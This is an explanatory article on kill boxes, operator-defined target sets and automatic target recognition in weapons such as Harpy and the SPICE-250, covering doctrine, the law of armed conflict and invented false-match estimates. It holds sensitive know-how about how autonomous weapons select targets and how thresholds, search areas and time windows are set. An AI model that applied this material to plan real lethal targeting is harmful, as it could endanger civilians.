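# Kill boxes and operator-defined target sets in AI-assisted targeting, and who is accountable for the strikes

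## What are a kill box and a target set?

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, classify or recommend objects for military attack. Armed forces aim most guided weapons at a specific object, such as a bridge at known coordinates or a tank in a gunner's sight. With some weapons, people instead set an area, a time period and a class of target, and software determines which object in the area belongs to that class. The area may be a kill box, a US military planning tool that dates from the 1970s. A target set consists of the classes that people have approved for attack.

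Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and can circle until it finds something to hit, over a square of farmland ten kilometres on a side. Its task is to find and strike mobile rocket launchers between 14:00 and 15:00. People make most of the decisions. They judge that the square is likely to contain launchers and few civilians, and they choose the hour, the weapon and the target class "rocket launcher". Someone, perhaps an engineer years earlier, has set how closely an object must resemble a launcher for the software to count it as one. The software then classifies a long vehicle under some trees as a launcher and rejects a timber lorry two fields away. If nobody has to confirm the match, no person has chosen the vehicle that the drone hits.

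### The kill box in US doctrine

US planners use kill boxes to keep friendly forces out of each other's way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) defines a kill box as a three-dimensional "fire support coordination measure", the military's term for a line or area on the map that fixes where units may fire and whom they must ask first. Planners normally build one by combining a ground measure with one for the airspace above it, and they publish its start time and duration. While the box is active, aircraft may attack surface targets in it without coordinating further with the commander who set it up. They also don't need terminal attack control, in which a qualified controller directs an attacking aircraft and clears it to release its weapons.

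A kill box's restrictions also keep ground troops and uninvolved aircraft from entering. Where artillery fires into the same box, limits on altitude or timing separate the shells from the aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a kill box "a measure, not a mission," so a commander who opens one has not ordered any particular strike.

The name has not always meant this. Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up the first grids in the late 1970s to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery, according to Fillman and DeFore (2022), in *Kill Box Update 2022*. In the 1991 Gulf War, air forces used kill boxes to hunt Iraqi ground forces and mobile targets beyond the fire support coordination line, past which air strikes needed less detailed clearance from ground commanders. Each box was about 30 nautical miles long and slightly less wide, as Neuenswander, Bielinski and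 Smith (2008), in *Kill Box Update*, recount. (They give the size as 30 degrees by 30 degrees, which would take in most of the Middle East; 30 minutes of arc fits the mileage.)

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Day of the Killer Scouts* (April 1993) gives the area of one kill box as 900 square nautical miles, or about 3,100 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg. A later article in the magazine uses "kill box" for smaller squares, 15 miles on a side, into which the staff divided each 30-mile block. Boxes of either size were far too large for anyone to treat everything inside as a target, so the air force had F-16 pilots, nicknamed Killer Scouts, patrol assigned areas and made them responsible for identifying targets. When a target on the day's orders proved invalid, they sent the arriving fighters to a backup.

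The grid narrowed the search, and a pilot overhead decided what to hit. With recognition software, the box can stay the same while the weapon, rather than the pilot, selects what to hit.

The term's meaning changed over the next decade. In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, US Central Command's air staff labelled every 30-by-30 cell in the theatre a kill box and divided each into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles. Aircraft attacked in a cell only when it was "open", and while it was open, ground forces kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude. Because every cell was called a kill box whether it was open or not, crews came to use kill boxes as a general map reference. A controller might send an aircraft to kill box 18I to refuel. Neuenswander and colleagues report that reviewers after the invasion wanted to reserve the term for places where aircraft were "supposed to kill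 something". Some of those reviewers also thought the name "kill box" was too barbaric, but they did not get it changed.

In June 2005, the services adopted a common manual that for the first time classed the kill box as a fire support coordination measure and separated it from the map grid. The manual set out two types. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the headquarters that established the box. A purple kill box also allows indirect fire from the ground, such as artillery and rockets, usually with a minimum altitude for the aircraft and a maximum height for the shells.

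The 2005 manual assumed that the forces' command software would adopt the new measure, but Fillman and DeFore report that it never did. The air force's planning system kept using a 2004 message format that had no usable code for a kill box, so units improvised. A 2020 review was the first to find that parts of the 2014 and 2018 manuals could not work on the digital systems in the field. A joint test in 2021 produced a format that worked, and confirmed that staffs at every level still have to track by hand which boxes are open. The current manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so the 2019 joint publication has the fullest official definition open to the public.

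### What a kill box permits

Fillman and DeFore describe the entire purpose of an open kill box as showing that friendly forces have already coordinated, so that crews can strike faster. That coordination does not establish that a given vehicle in the box is a lawful target, so the choice of target must still be justified separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that fires in a kill box should comply with the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) and with the law of war, and that designating one is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". They give the same warning about the free-fire area, the most permissive area on the map, into which any weapon system may fire without further coordination.

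Positive identification is also still required after a kill box is opened. The term means reasonable certainty, reached just before attack, that a specific object is a valid military target. Most strikes in a kill box are on targets that appear too late for the normal planning cycle, and crews may have only minutes to deal with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that positive identification and the criteria for validating a target apply to these strikes too, even when a single aircrew carries out every step from detection to attack. It is harder to picture what meets that standard when the only evidence is a score from recognition software than when a pilot can see the vehicle.

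Planners can also draw no-fire areas within a box, for example around a hospital or a special forces team that has to stay there. These areas take priority over the general permission to strike.

A kill box is different from a "kill zone", though the two are easily confused. A kill zone was traditionally the ground an ambush covers with fire. In Ukraine, the term now refers to the belt along the front where drones are so dense that movement is close to suicidal. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who puts the belt at roughly 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line. Other assessments put it at 15 to 20 kilometres and widening. No headquarters drew this belt or can close it at a set time, and calling it a kill zone describes the danger there without giving anyone permission to act. A commander could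 open a kill box inside the kill zone or a hundred kilometres behind it.

### From a target set to a match score

The box sets where and when a weapon may strike. People decide separately what it may strike, by approving either a list of objects, such as six named bridges, or a class, such as "tracked air-defence vehicles". The approved list or class is the target set. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) uses the phrase more loosely, for any group of related targets that planners weigh together. It also notes that aircraft waiting on airborne alert may receive a kill box instead of a specific target, normally with a target priority list. The people who write that list fix the target set before the crew finds any targets.

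A crew can apply a class such as "air-defence vehicle" with common sense, but for a weapon someone has to restate it as a target profile, meaning the sensor conditions (such as shape, heat or radar emission) under which the weapon treats an object as a target. Much can be lost in this step, because the target set defines targets by what they are, while the profile defines them by how they appear to a sensor. For example, the U.S. Air Force observes that the heat of running engines makes mobile units easy for sensors to find, but a bread van's engine is hot too. The van is a look-alike: a civilian, friendly or decoy object that the software may mistake for a target. A narrower profile matches fewer look-alikes but also misses more real targets that are muddy, half hidden or parked with the engine cold.

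Automatic target recognition (ATR) software does the matching. It detects objects in sensor data, such as a possible vehicle in an image, then assigns each one to a class, typically with a score for how well it matches. The confidence threshold is the score an object must reach before the software treats it as a target.

Suppose the loitering munition's software scores the vehicle under the trees at 0.84 for "rocket launcher". The vehicle counts as a target if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.90. Whoever set the threshold decided how much doubt was acceptable, probably without knowing which field the drone would fly over. The score measures how closely the vehicle resembles the examples that the developers used, so 0.84 does not necessarily mean an 84 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

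### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision support

The same recognition software can be used in very different systems, and the usual way to classify them is by who selects the target. The most widely cited definitions come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, annotates the directive line by line in *NOTEWORTHY*.

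An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The example most often given is Aegis, an established air-defence system on US warships. In some of its modes, Aegis can engage incoming missiles by itself. According to the Lieber Institute article, the captain chooses beforehand among sets of engagement rules for different threats rather than approving each intercept. Operators can still step in and stop it, so under the Pentagon's definition, Aegis in these modes is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

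A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles, including those that lock on after launch, are the standard example. Such a missile steers itself, and nobody controls it during the last part of its flight. It counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and the crew follows procedures meant to ensure that the chosen target is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If those procedures fail, the missile can home in on something nobody selected.

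Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the term "specific target group", which the Directive did not define until 2023. The current text limits it to a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the document. Under this definition, a loitering munition that strikes "any rocket launcher in this square" is an autonomous weapon, because rocket launchers are a class of target even if the area is small and the time window short. If the same drone sends back a picture and waits for an operator to pick the vehicle, it is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. Because the same hardware can do both, US policy applies the rules for autonomous weapons to any weapon with both modes.

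A decision-support system informs or recommends targeting decisions but does not itself apply force. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, brings sensor feeds together on one display and marks possible targets for staff to consider. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover this kind of software. In practice, the difference between such software and an autonomous weapon can be smaller than the legal distinction suggests, because an officer who approves a marked object after a few seconds may be relying on the same sort of label and score that would have triggered the weapon.

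### The three basic rules of the law of armed conflict

The same three rules apply to all these systems. Their best-known version is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

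The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the U.S. Air Force has its commanders and aircrews apply nearly the same test to operations in cities.

Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on a strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

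These duties fall on people and states. In his Lieber Institute article, Carey insists that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon, and that the system itself bears no legal burden. He holds this view even though he thinks human approval of every strike is no longer workable on a battlefield full of jamming.

How far a target set can satisfy the rule of distinction depends on the class of object that people choose. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so recognising it correctly largely establishes that it is a military objective. A pickup truck becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, which may change within a day and can't be determined from the truck's shape. A target profile reveals even less about proportionality, which depends on who is near the vehicle and how much military advantage destroying it would bring that day.

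## How does an operator tell a weapon what to attack, where and for how long?

Before the operator sends the loitering munition over the farmland, other people have already made most of the decisions that determine what it will hit. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that people use "target selection" for two different events. The first is specifying the target's parameters in software during development and programming, which people always do. The second is matching an object to those parameters after activation, which the software in an autonomous weapon does without a person.

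Armed forces publish little about the settings of particular weapons. Doctrine and manufacturers' statements suggest the usual division of labour below, though individual weapons differ. The examples are two Israeli weapons. Harpy is a loitering munition that hunts for radars, and the SPICE-250 is a glide bomb to which its maker, Rafael, added recognition software in 2019.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | When | Can it change after launch? |
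|---|---|---|---|
| Approve target classes | Political leaders and the force commander | Before the mission, often before the campaign | Only if the weapon has a data link and an operator re-targets it within the approved classes |
| Build and load target profiles | The manufacturer and programming staff build them; planners or crew choose which to use | Years to hours before launch; a SPICE-250 pilot can choose the target type in flight, before release | Normally no |
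| Set the confidence threshold | The armed force that uses the weapon, within what the manufacturer allows | Before launch | Normally no |
| Set priorities among several matches | The commander ranks the classes; planners or programming staff enter the ranking | Before launch | The software applies the ranking; an operator with a link may overrule it |
| Draw search and exclusion areas | Planners draw them and the commander approves them | Mission planning | Not without a link |
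| Set the time window | Planners and the commander, within the limits of fuel | Mission planning | An operator with a link can end the search early |
| Set abort conditions | The manufacturer builds in automatic ones; the commander and crew decide when a person should step in | Design and mission planning | Harpy breaks off if the radar stops transmitting; a SPICE-250 crew can abort until a few seconds before impact |

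### Approving the classes: NATO's targeting cycle

In a NATO operation, the first decision about what to attack is political. According to *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, gives the force commander goals and a list of approved target sets. These are broad categories, such as "ground forces and facilities" or electric power. The Council may also name priorities, such as mobile rocket launchers. A commander who wants to attack something outside the approved sets must ask the Council first. Approved sets can include civilian installations, but forces may lawfully attack these only if they qualify as military objectives.

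The commander's staff then work through a cycle of six phases. They analyse the commander's goals, develop and validate targets, compare the available weapons and other means, and assign them to a unit. The unit plans and carries out the mission, and staff assess the result. Most of the narrowing of targets happens in the second phase, which Sari (2026) traces through NATO's 2021 doctrine in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Analysts identify an object, describe what it does and put it on a Candidate Target List. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. In a validation review, staff assess whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement. Objects that pass go on the Joint Target List, or on a Restricted Target List if conditions apply, while a No-Strike List covers what forces must not attack. Staff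 nominate and rank targets for the coming period, and the commander approves the resulting Joint Prioritized Target List, which amounts to an order to attack. The crew must still positively identify the target just before striking.

A target that appears too late for this process goes through a compressed version called dynamic targeting, in which a single cell may find, fix and track it, clear the attack and carry it out.

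Roorda points out that the targeting cycle contains two kinds of target at any moment. Some are specific, such as "enemy vehicle X at location Y". Others belong to a set that commanders have chosen as a whole, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and nobody has yet developed or validated them individually. A guided bomb normally receives a specific target, whereas a searching weapon receives a target type. Staff consider the searching weapon alongside every other means of attack in the third phase, the commander assigns it in the fourth, and the unit launches it in the fifth. The software then performs a short version of dynamic targeting by itself, scanning the area, comparing what it detects with the target profile, and treating a match as both validation and approval.

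Roorda treats the last decision a person can make as the one that matters. If someone programs a platform to find and attack tanks in a certain area, that decision is to launch the platform, even though the munition fires later. Whoever launches it must therefore first judge the situation on the ground, the weapon's likely behaviour, the quality of the intelligence, and how much might change before the strike. They must also know the legal and operational requirements well enough to tell whether the expected effects will meet them. Because people do this planning, Roorda concludes that such weapons are never truly autonomous.

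That is convincing about the class and less so about the object. The checks in the second phase work on a file about one particular bridge or vehicle, and no such file exists for the launcher that a searching weapon happens to find. Sari adds that checking the intelligence is one of the harder steps to automate, because it depends on judging how credible a source is. (Whether the law allows a force to do its checking before launch is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

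### Building the profile

Once the class has approval, someone has to build its target profile. *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British campaign group Article 36, distinguishes two kinds of weapon. Some apply force to a "where and when". A gunner who shells a crossroads at noon specifies the target by place and time, and the shell needs no description of what stands there. Others apply force to a "what". The commander doesn't know exactly where or when these weapons will strike, so they need a stored description of the target, and they strike whatever fits it.

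Landmines are the simplest case. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off when something presses on it with more than 10 kilograms. The designer meant it for enemy soldiers, but it can measure only pressure, so its profile also includes civilians, livestock and cars. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms is triggered by fewer unintended objects, because fewer things are that heavy. Better sensors allow more precise profiles. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. Still, a profile is "always only an approximation of intent", and the more objects a weapon encounters, the more likely it is to strike something it was not meant to. The search area and time window determine how many objects it encounters, so a crude profile needs tighter limits on both.

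To set those limits sensibly, a commander needs to know everything that fits the profile, including things nobody wants to hit. If testers tried a weapon that homes on engine heat only on armoured vehicles, they might tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, when it could also attack buses. Commanders need to know these practical consequences and depend on the testers to explain them, but Article 36 doesn't expect them to know the sensor values themselves.

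US designers have also used the target profile as a safeguard. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains that US autonomous weapons compare each object with a library of approved targets and don't attack if it isn't there. (Work was US deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017 and favours such weapons.) The library makes not attacking the default, but it doesn't prevent an attack on a look-alike that matches an entry.

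Some designers and diplomats have proposed adding profiles of things a weapon must not hit, so that it would shut down if it detected one, such as an ambulance. Article 36 objects that the law already presumes objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A list of recognisable protected things would shift the burden onto civilians to resemble something on the list. An ambulance under mud or camouflage netting might not match, and armies might misuse the red cross once they knew that it stopped weapons from firing. These are good reasons not to use such a profile in place of other limits. A force that kept all its other limits and added the profile as one more reason to hold fire would avoid shifting the burden onto civilians, but armies would still be tempted to misuse the red cross.

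### A radar's signal and a vehicle's appearance

Planners program Harpy before launch to fly to a loitering area, where it circles and listens for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a stored library of known air-defence systems, and when it finds a match it dives onto the transmitter. Sari, who takes these details from the manufacturer and other published descriptions, notes that a force can launch it without knowing where the radars are. It can search for about two and a half hours and fly more than 300 miles. An ordinary anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM also homes on emissions, but crews normally fire it at a particular radar they have already found.

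The emission is a good guide because an air-defence radar has to transmit to find aircraft, and the signal differs between models. A radar that isn't transmitting isn't searching for aircraft at that moment, and Harpy can't detect it. In Sari's terms, the weapon confirms its target by the same feature that defines the category. A bread van gives off no such signal, even if it looks like a radar truck from above.

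Even so, the match is better evidence of the radar's type than of who owns it. Two armies may operate the same model, and a decoy can imitate its signal.

A learned image is less closely tied to its class. A rocket launcher belongs to its class because it fires rockets, but a camera records only wheels, a long box and perhaps a shadow. Recognition software learns which combinations of such features usually go with launchers and uses them to identify the class. Sari calls them proxy features, and the weapon's reliability depends on how closely they match actual membership of the class.

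On the SPICE-250, people build the profile from three-dimensional models and load it into the bomb. The software is meant to pick out a target, such as a convoy, from other vehicles that it has learned to ignore. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Gideon Weiss, a marketing executive at Rafael, says that the algorithm is "indifferent" to the data used to model a target, and that more representative data makes recognition more robust in real life. So the user can model many sorts of object, and a poor set of models produces a poor profile even if nothing is wrong with the bomb.

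The bomb also has an older matching method for fixed targets. Janes reports that the bomb compares the live picture from its seeker with reference images of the location, which planners have stored for that mission. A match confirms that the bomb has arrived at a particular building. A moving vehicle has no fixed location to compare, so the software has to recognise the type of vehicle.

It can also be hard for anyone to say what a learned profile contains. A landmine's profile is "more than 10 kilograms", but with machine learning, Article 36 warns, people may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and the objects that trigger it wrongly may look nothing like the target to a human eye. Commanders who know that engine heat sets off a weapon can keep it away from buses. Without that kind of knowledge, they have to rely on test results and on the battlefield resembling the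 test range.

Profiles also change over time. According to C4ISRNET, the aircraft's bomb rack records video or still images from each weapon until impact, and Rafael intends to use these recordings for later rounds of learning. Updating profiles between missions lets users keep up with an enemy who changes camouflage, but the bomb may then carry a different profile from the one tested a year earlier. Article 36 accepts changes between uses if someone approves the new profile and the commander understands it. It would prohibit weapons that can change their own profile during use, because the commander would have judged the attack by conditions that no longer applied. Schraagen expects commanders to refuse such weapons anyway because they would be too unpredictable to trust.

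### Threshold and priorities

Rafael lets its customers set the confidence threshold. Weiss told C4ISRNET that users decide how to "define target recognition probabilities". "Users" could mean a defence ministry, an air force's programming staff or the pilot, and these people know very different things about the area the bomb will fly over. Sari likewise lists the required level of certainty among the choices people make before launch, for both Harpy and the SPICE-250.

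In human-run targeting, the rough counterpart to a software threshold is the target selection standard. NATO commanders use these standards to set how accurate and recent a detection must be before anyone acts on it. The standards also cover the permitted error in an object's location, its minimum size, and whether it is moving. Staff can read such a standard and argue about it more easily than they can argue about a threshold of 0.80, whose meaning depends on the examples used to train the software.

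The ranking matters when several objects pass the threshold. Sari imagines a weapon like the SPICE-250 set to search for two classes, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery. People decide beforehand which class comes first, and the software ranks the objects it finds and divides the attack among them. The threshold and the ranking can interact in ways that the person who sets one of them may not expect. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the software scores one vehicle at 0.81 for "air-defence system" and another at 0.97 for "artillery". If air defence ranks first, the weapon attacks the vehicle with the weaker match.

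### Rules that a ship's crew can change

Because Aegis stays on the ship, its crew doesn't lose access to the settings, as they would with a weapon that can't be adjusted after launch. Work explains that Aegis and Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, have automatic modes for air or missile raids too large for human operators to handle. The Navy calls the sets of engagement rules that a captain chooses beforehand "doctrine", a narrower use of the word than usual.

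Public documents describe how this works for US warship combat systems in general. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to people entering doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and tactical surroundings. The captain sets other limits in written orders. The Navy training material *Battle Orders* tells captains to decide how much freedom the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's weapons on watch, has to release them. It recommends engagement criteria or pre-planned responses so that weapons are ready if a calm situation suddenly turns into combat. So the captain controls automatic fire partly through the software's settings and partly through orders to the people who supervise it.

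The settings can be very simple. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, the automatic guns that protect ships at close range, date from the 1970s and use no AI. They search for, track and fire at anything that matches a profile of speed and angle of approach, and Schraagen notes that operators set the upper and lower limits. These criteria, like Harpy's radar signal, describe what an object is doing, and few civilian objects dive at a warship as fast as a missile. But they don't show whose object it is. According to Schraagen, the guns will also destroy a friendly object that fits the criteria, so crews use them only as a last resort.

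Work emphasizes that crews can quickly switch Aegis and Patriot back to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. A later section covers what happened when Patriot crews had only seconds to do so.

### The search area and the time window

Work calls weapons such as Harpy "bounded search weapons" and says that people often call the area these weapons search a kill box. This use of the term is looser than the doctrinal one, because the boundary of the search area determines which objects the weapon's software will compare with its target profile.

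The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in service from the early 1980s and since retired, shows how the area a weapon must search grows with the time since launch. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If the ship wasn't there when the missile arrived, the missile searched the waters the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. A ship with a top speed of 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point after half an hour, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the circle is four times as large and may contain ships other than the target. The Navy never used the missile in combat.

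The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a response to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and then drove off to hide. According to Work, it could fly out about 70 miles, search a kill box of 62 square miles and destroy any object whose signature matched its library. That box is about a nineteenth the size of those that pilots patrolled in 1991. LOCAAS could search a larger area when targets were nearer because it had more fuel left, so fuel was in effect one limit on where and how long it could search. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link would have let an operator check its targets, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

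Britain's Brimstone anti-armour missile works on the same principle in one of its modes. According to public accounts, the crew can set the area where its radar seeker looks for vehicles, so that the missile doesn't search while flying over friendly troops, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no vehicles in that area.

The danger of a long time window depends on what may enter the area while the window is open. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine by sound. It could wait far longer than a loitering munition can fly, but Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there was nothing civilian at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

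Roorda lists ways for a planner to act on this. The planner can shrink the area, shorten the time between the decision and the strike, choose a place with little in it, or gather more intelligence first. Troops can seal off the area so that the situation doesn't change after launch. The planner can also restrict the target types to those that don't resemble nearby civilian objects, so a target profile that suits one valley may not suit the next. Roorda expects commanders to place tighter limits on more sophisticated weapons because they find it harder to predict what those weapons will do.

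Exclusion areas need the same attention. A pilot who knows there is a hospital inside a kill box can avoid it, but a weapon that searches for its own targets will avoid it only if someone has entered the hospital's boundary in the weapon's software or drawn the search area to leave the hospital out.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 now calls for testing to show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. The 2012 wording, which Work quotes, covered only the time frame. The 2023 revision also softened the testing requirement from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", as Scharre notes.

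### Calling off the attack

An automatic abort rule works only for conditions that the weapon can sense. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy loses its only evidence of the target and breaks off its attack. It has no such rule for a school bus that pulls up beside the radar, because a bus emits no signal that Harpy could recognize.

For anything else, a person has to intervene, which requires a data link and enough time. The SPICE-250 has a two-way data link and sends back video, so, as Weiss told C4ISRNET, the crew can abort or re-target it until a few seconds before impact. They can do this only while the link works and someone is watching.

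Work argues against making such a link compulsory. The CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and Work fears that a strict rule would push commanders back to unguided bombs that cause more harm. The example supports his argument well for weapons that act within seconds over a group of vehicles that someone has already chosen. It is weaker for a munition that circles for two hours, where an operator could watch and the obstacles are cost and vulnerability to attack, as they were for LOCAAS.

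### When the assigned target is missing

The pilot of an aircraft carrying Rafael's SPICE-250 bombs selects a target type during the flight and allocates a target to each weapon, according to the company's own announcement in Valpolini (2019), *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*. The bombs fly towards the target area on inertial navigation, and the recognition software takes over as they approach. Each bomb then homes on its own target, either autonomously or with a person supervising. A bomb that attacks only the vehicle the pilot chose fits the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

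C4ISRNET asked Weiss whether the software would select a second vehicle if the bomb couldn't find the first. Weiss replied that this depended on "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". The outlet also reported that automatic selection of a secondary target might become part of a later upgrade if enough customers wanted it. These answers don't quite match, because Weiss described a policy for users to set and the outlet described a feature that the bomb didn't yet have, but in both cases Rafael left the decision to its customers.

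Three air forces could therefore use almost the same bomb in three ways. One might order its crews to abort when the assigned vehicle is missing. Another might have the pilot look at the video and pick a replacement, so a person would still select each target. A third might buy the upgrade and switch it on, letting the software choose another vehicle of the same type, which would make the bomb an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Sari also concludes that the weapon's design doesn't permanently fix the boundary between human and machine selection, and that the operator can move it.

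Software can also take over some of the choosing before launch. Egozi reports in *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael's Precision Strike Reach* that operators of the longer-range version of the bomb can define each weapon's target type, location and strike parameters by hand from the cockpit or through automated mission-planning tools. A pilot who accepts the tool's allocation has still formally assigned the targets. Weiss has promoted the bomb's independence, saying in FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* that it can "make out a target with no human involvement".

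Schraagen would say that none of this turns one kind of weapon into another. On this view, guided missiles and loitering munitions differ in degree, because people program the parameters of both, and debates should concentrate on how people set the bounds. The SPICE-250 partly supports this view, because a single policy setting can move it from one category to the other. An inspector who examined the bomb's airframe and seeker could not tell which policy its owner had chosen. But the setting matters greatly to the people in the second vehicle, because when automatic selection is on, nobody has looked at their vehicle before the bomb hits it.

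## How often would a recognition system pick the wrong object inside the box?

How often software selects the wrong vehicle depends on both its accuracy and what else is in the box. Software that mistakes one lorry in twenty for a rocket launcher will rarely go wrong in a desert with two lorries, but on a busy road it may select more lorries than launchers.

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Let T be the number of real targets in the box during the time window, and L the number of look-alikes. The detection rate, d, is the share of real targets that the software matches to its target profile, and the false-match rate, f, is the share of look-alikes that it matches. On average the software will make dT correct matches and fL wrong ones, so the share of its selections that are wrong is about

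fL / (dT + fL)

Suppose the square of farmland contains six launchers and 60 lorries, vans and tankers that resemble them. All the numbers in this example are invented. With d = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the software would make 5.4 correct matches and 3.0 wrong ones on average. About 36 per cent of the vehicles it selected would be look-alikes, even though it would reject 95 per cent of the look-alikes in the square. The other rows of the table each change one choice.

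| Invented case | T | L | d | f | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 36% |
| Stricter threshold | 6 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| Longer window that admits 30 more look-alikes | 6 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 45% |
| Smaller box with the same launchers | 6 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 12% |

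The stricter threshold and the smaller box give almost the same wrong share, but with the stricter threshold the software misses an average of 1.8 of the six launchers instead of 0.6, and a missed launcher can still fire. The smaller box leaves out no launchers, but only because someone knew where they were. If planners cut the box to a quarter of its size without knowing this, and the launchers are spread as evenly as the lorries, T falls to 1.5 and L to 15. The wrong share is then still 36 per cent, although fewer people are in danger because the average number of wrong matches drops from 3.0 to 0.75.

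### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula gives the average number of wrong matches per mission. In the starting case, about one mission in twenty would produce none, and about one in thirteen would produce six or more. Those odds assume that the software's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one lorry doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely.

Errors in recognition software often aren't independent, because they come from features that many objects share. Suppose the 5 per cent false-match rate comes entirely from one model of refrigerated lorry, which the software always mistakes for a launcher. The software would make no wrong matches in a box without these lorries and 20 at a depot with 20 of them. Firing a salvo doesn't protect against this if every weapon in it runs the same software, since each will make the same mistake.

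*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) considers a hypothetical mix of three kinds of non-target, which a weapon mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time. The average across the mix is 10 per cent. If one weapon mistakes an object for a target, the object is more likely to be of the most deceptive kind, so the chance that a second weapon makes the same mistake rises to 14.5 per cent. If two weapons had to agree before either attacked, they would therefore wrongly accept 1.45 per cent of non-targets, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. This calculation accounts only for differences between kinds of object. Jacques expects errors to be much more strongly correlated when weapons fly the same path in the same direction.

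Using the formula also requires knowing d and f. Jacques, an Air Force officer who had managed a programme for a weapon of this kind, considered the rate of false attacks the most critical factor in whether such weapons succeed. This rate is f multiplied by the number of confusing objects per square kilometre, so it changes with the place and the target. Jacques expected it to be far lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection. In a calculation with a single target, the chance of success began to fall rapidly above one false attack per 100 square kilometres. The invented farmland produces three false attacks in 100 square kilometres, which is three times that rate.

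Finally, the formula assumes enough weapons to strike every match. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, worked out what happens with a single weapon that is used up on the first match. If targets and false targets are both scattered at random at a constant density, their equations give the same share of wrong attacks as the formula. The results differ when there is exactly one target. In their example with one target and an average of 25 false ones, 37 per cent of attacks would be wrong, compared with 47 per cent under the formula, which counts every false match even though a single weapon can attack only one.

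### What a stricter threshold costs

Kish and colleagues also calculated how many real targets a cautious setting would miss. Their main example has ten false targets for every real one, the same ratio as on the farmland, and assumes a sensor whose detection and false-match rates both rise as the threshold drops. The threshold with the best chance of hitting a real target detects only 51 per cent of them, because a lower one would too often waste the weapon on a false target. At that setting, the weapon attacks a real target with probability 0.793 and a false one with probability 0.161.

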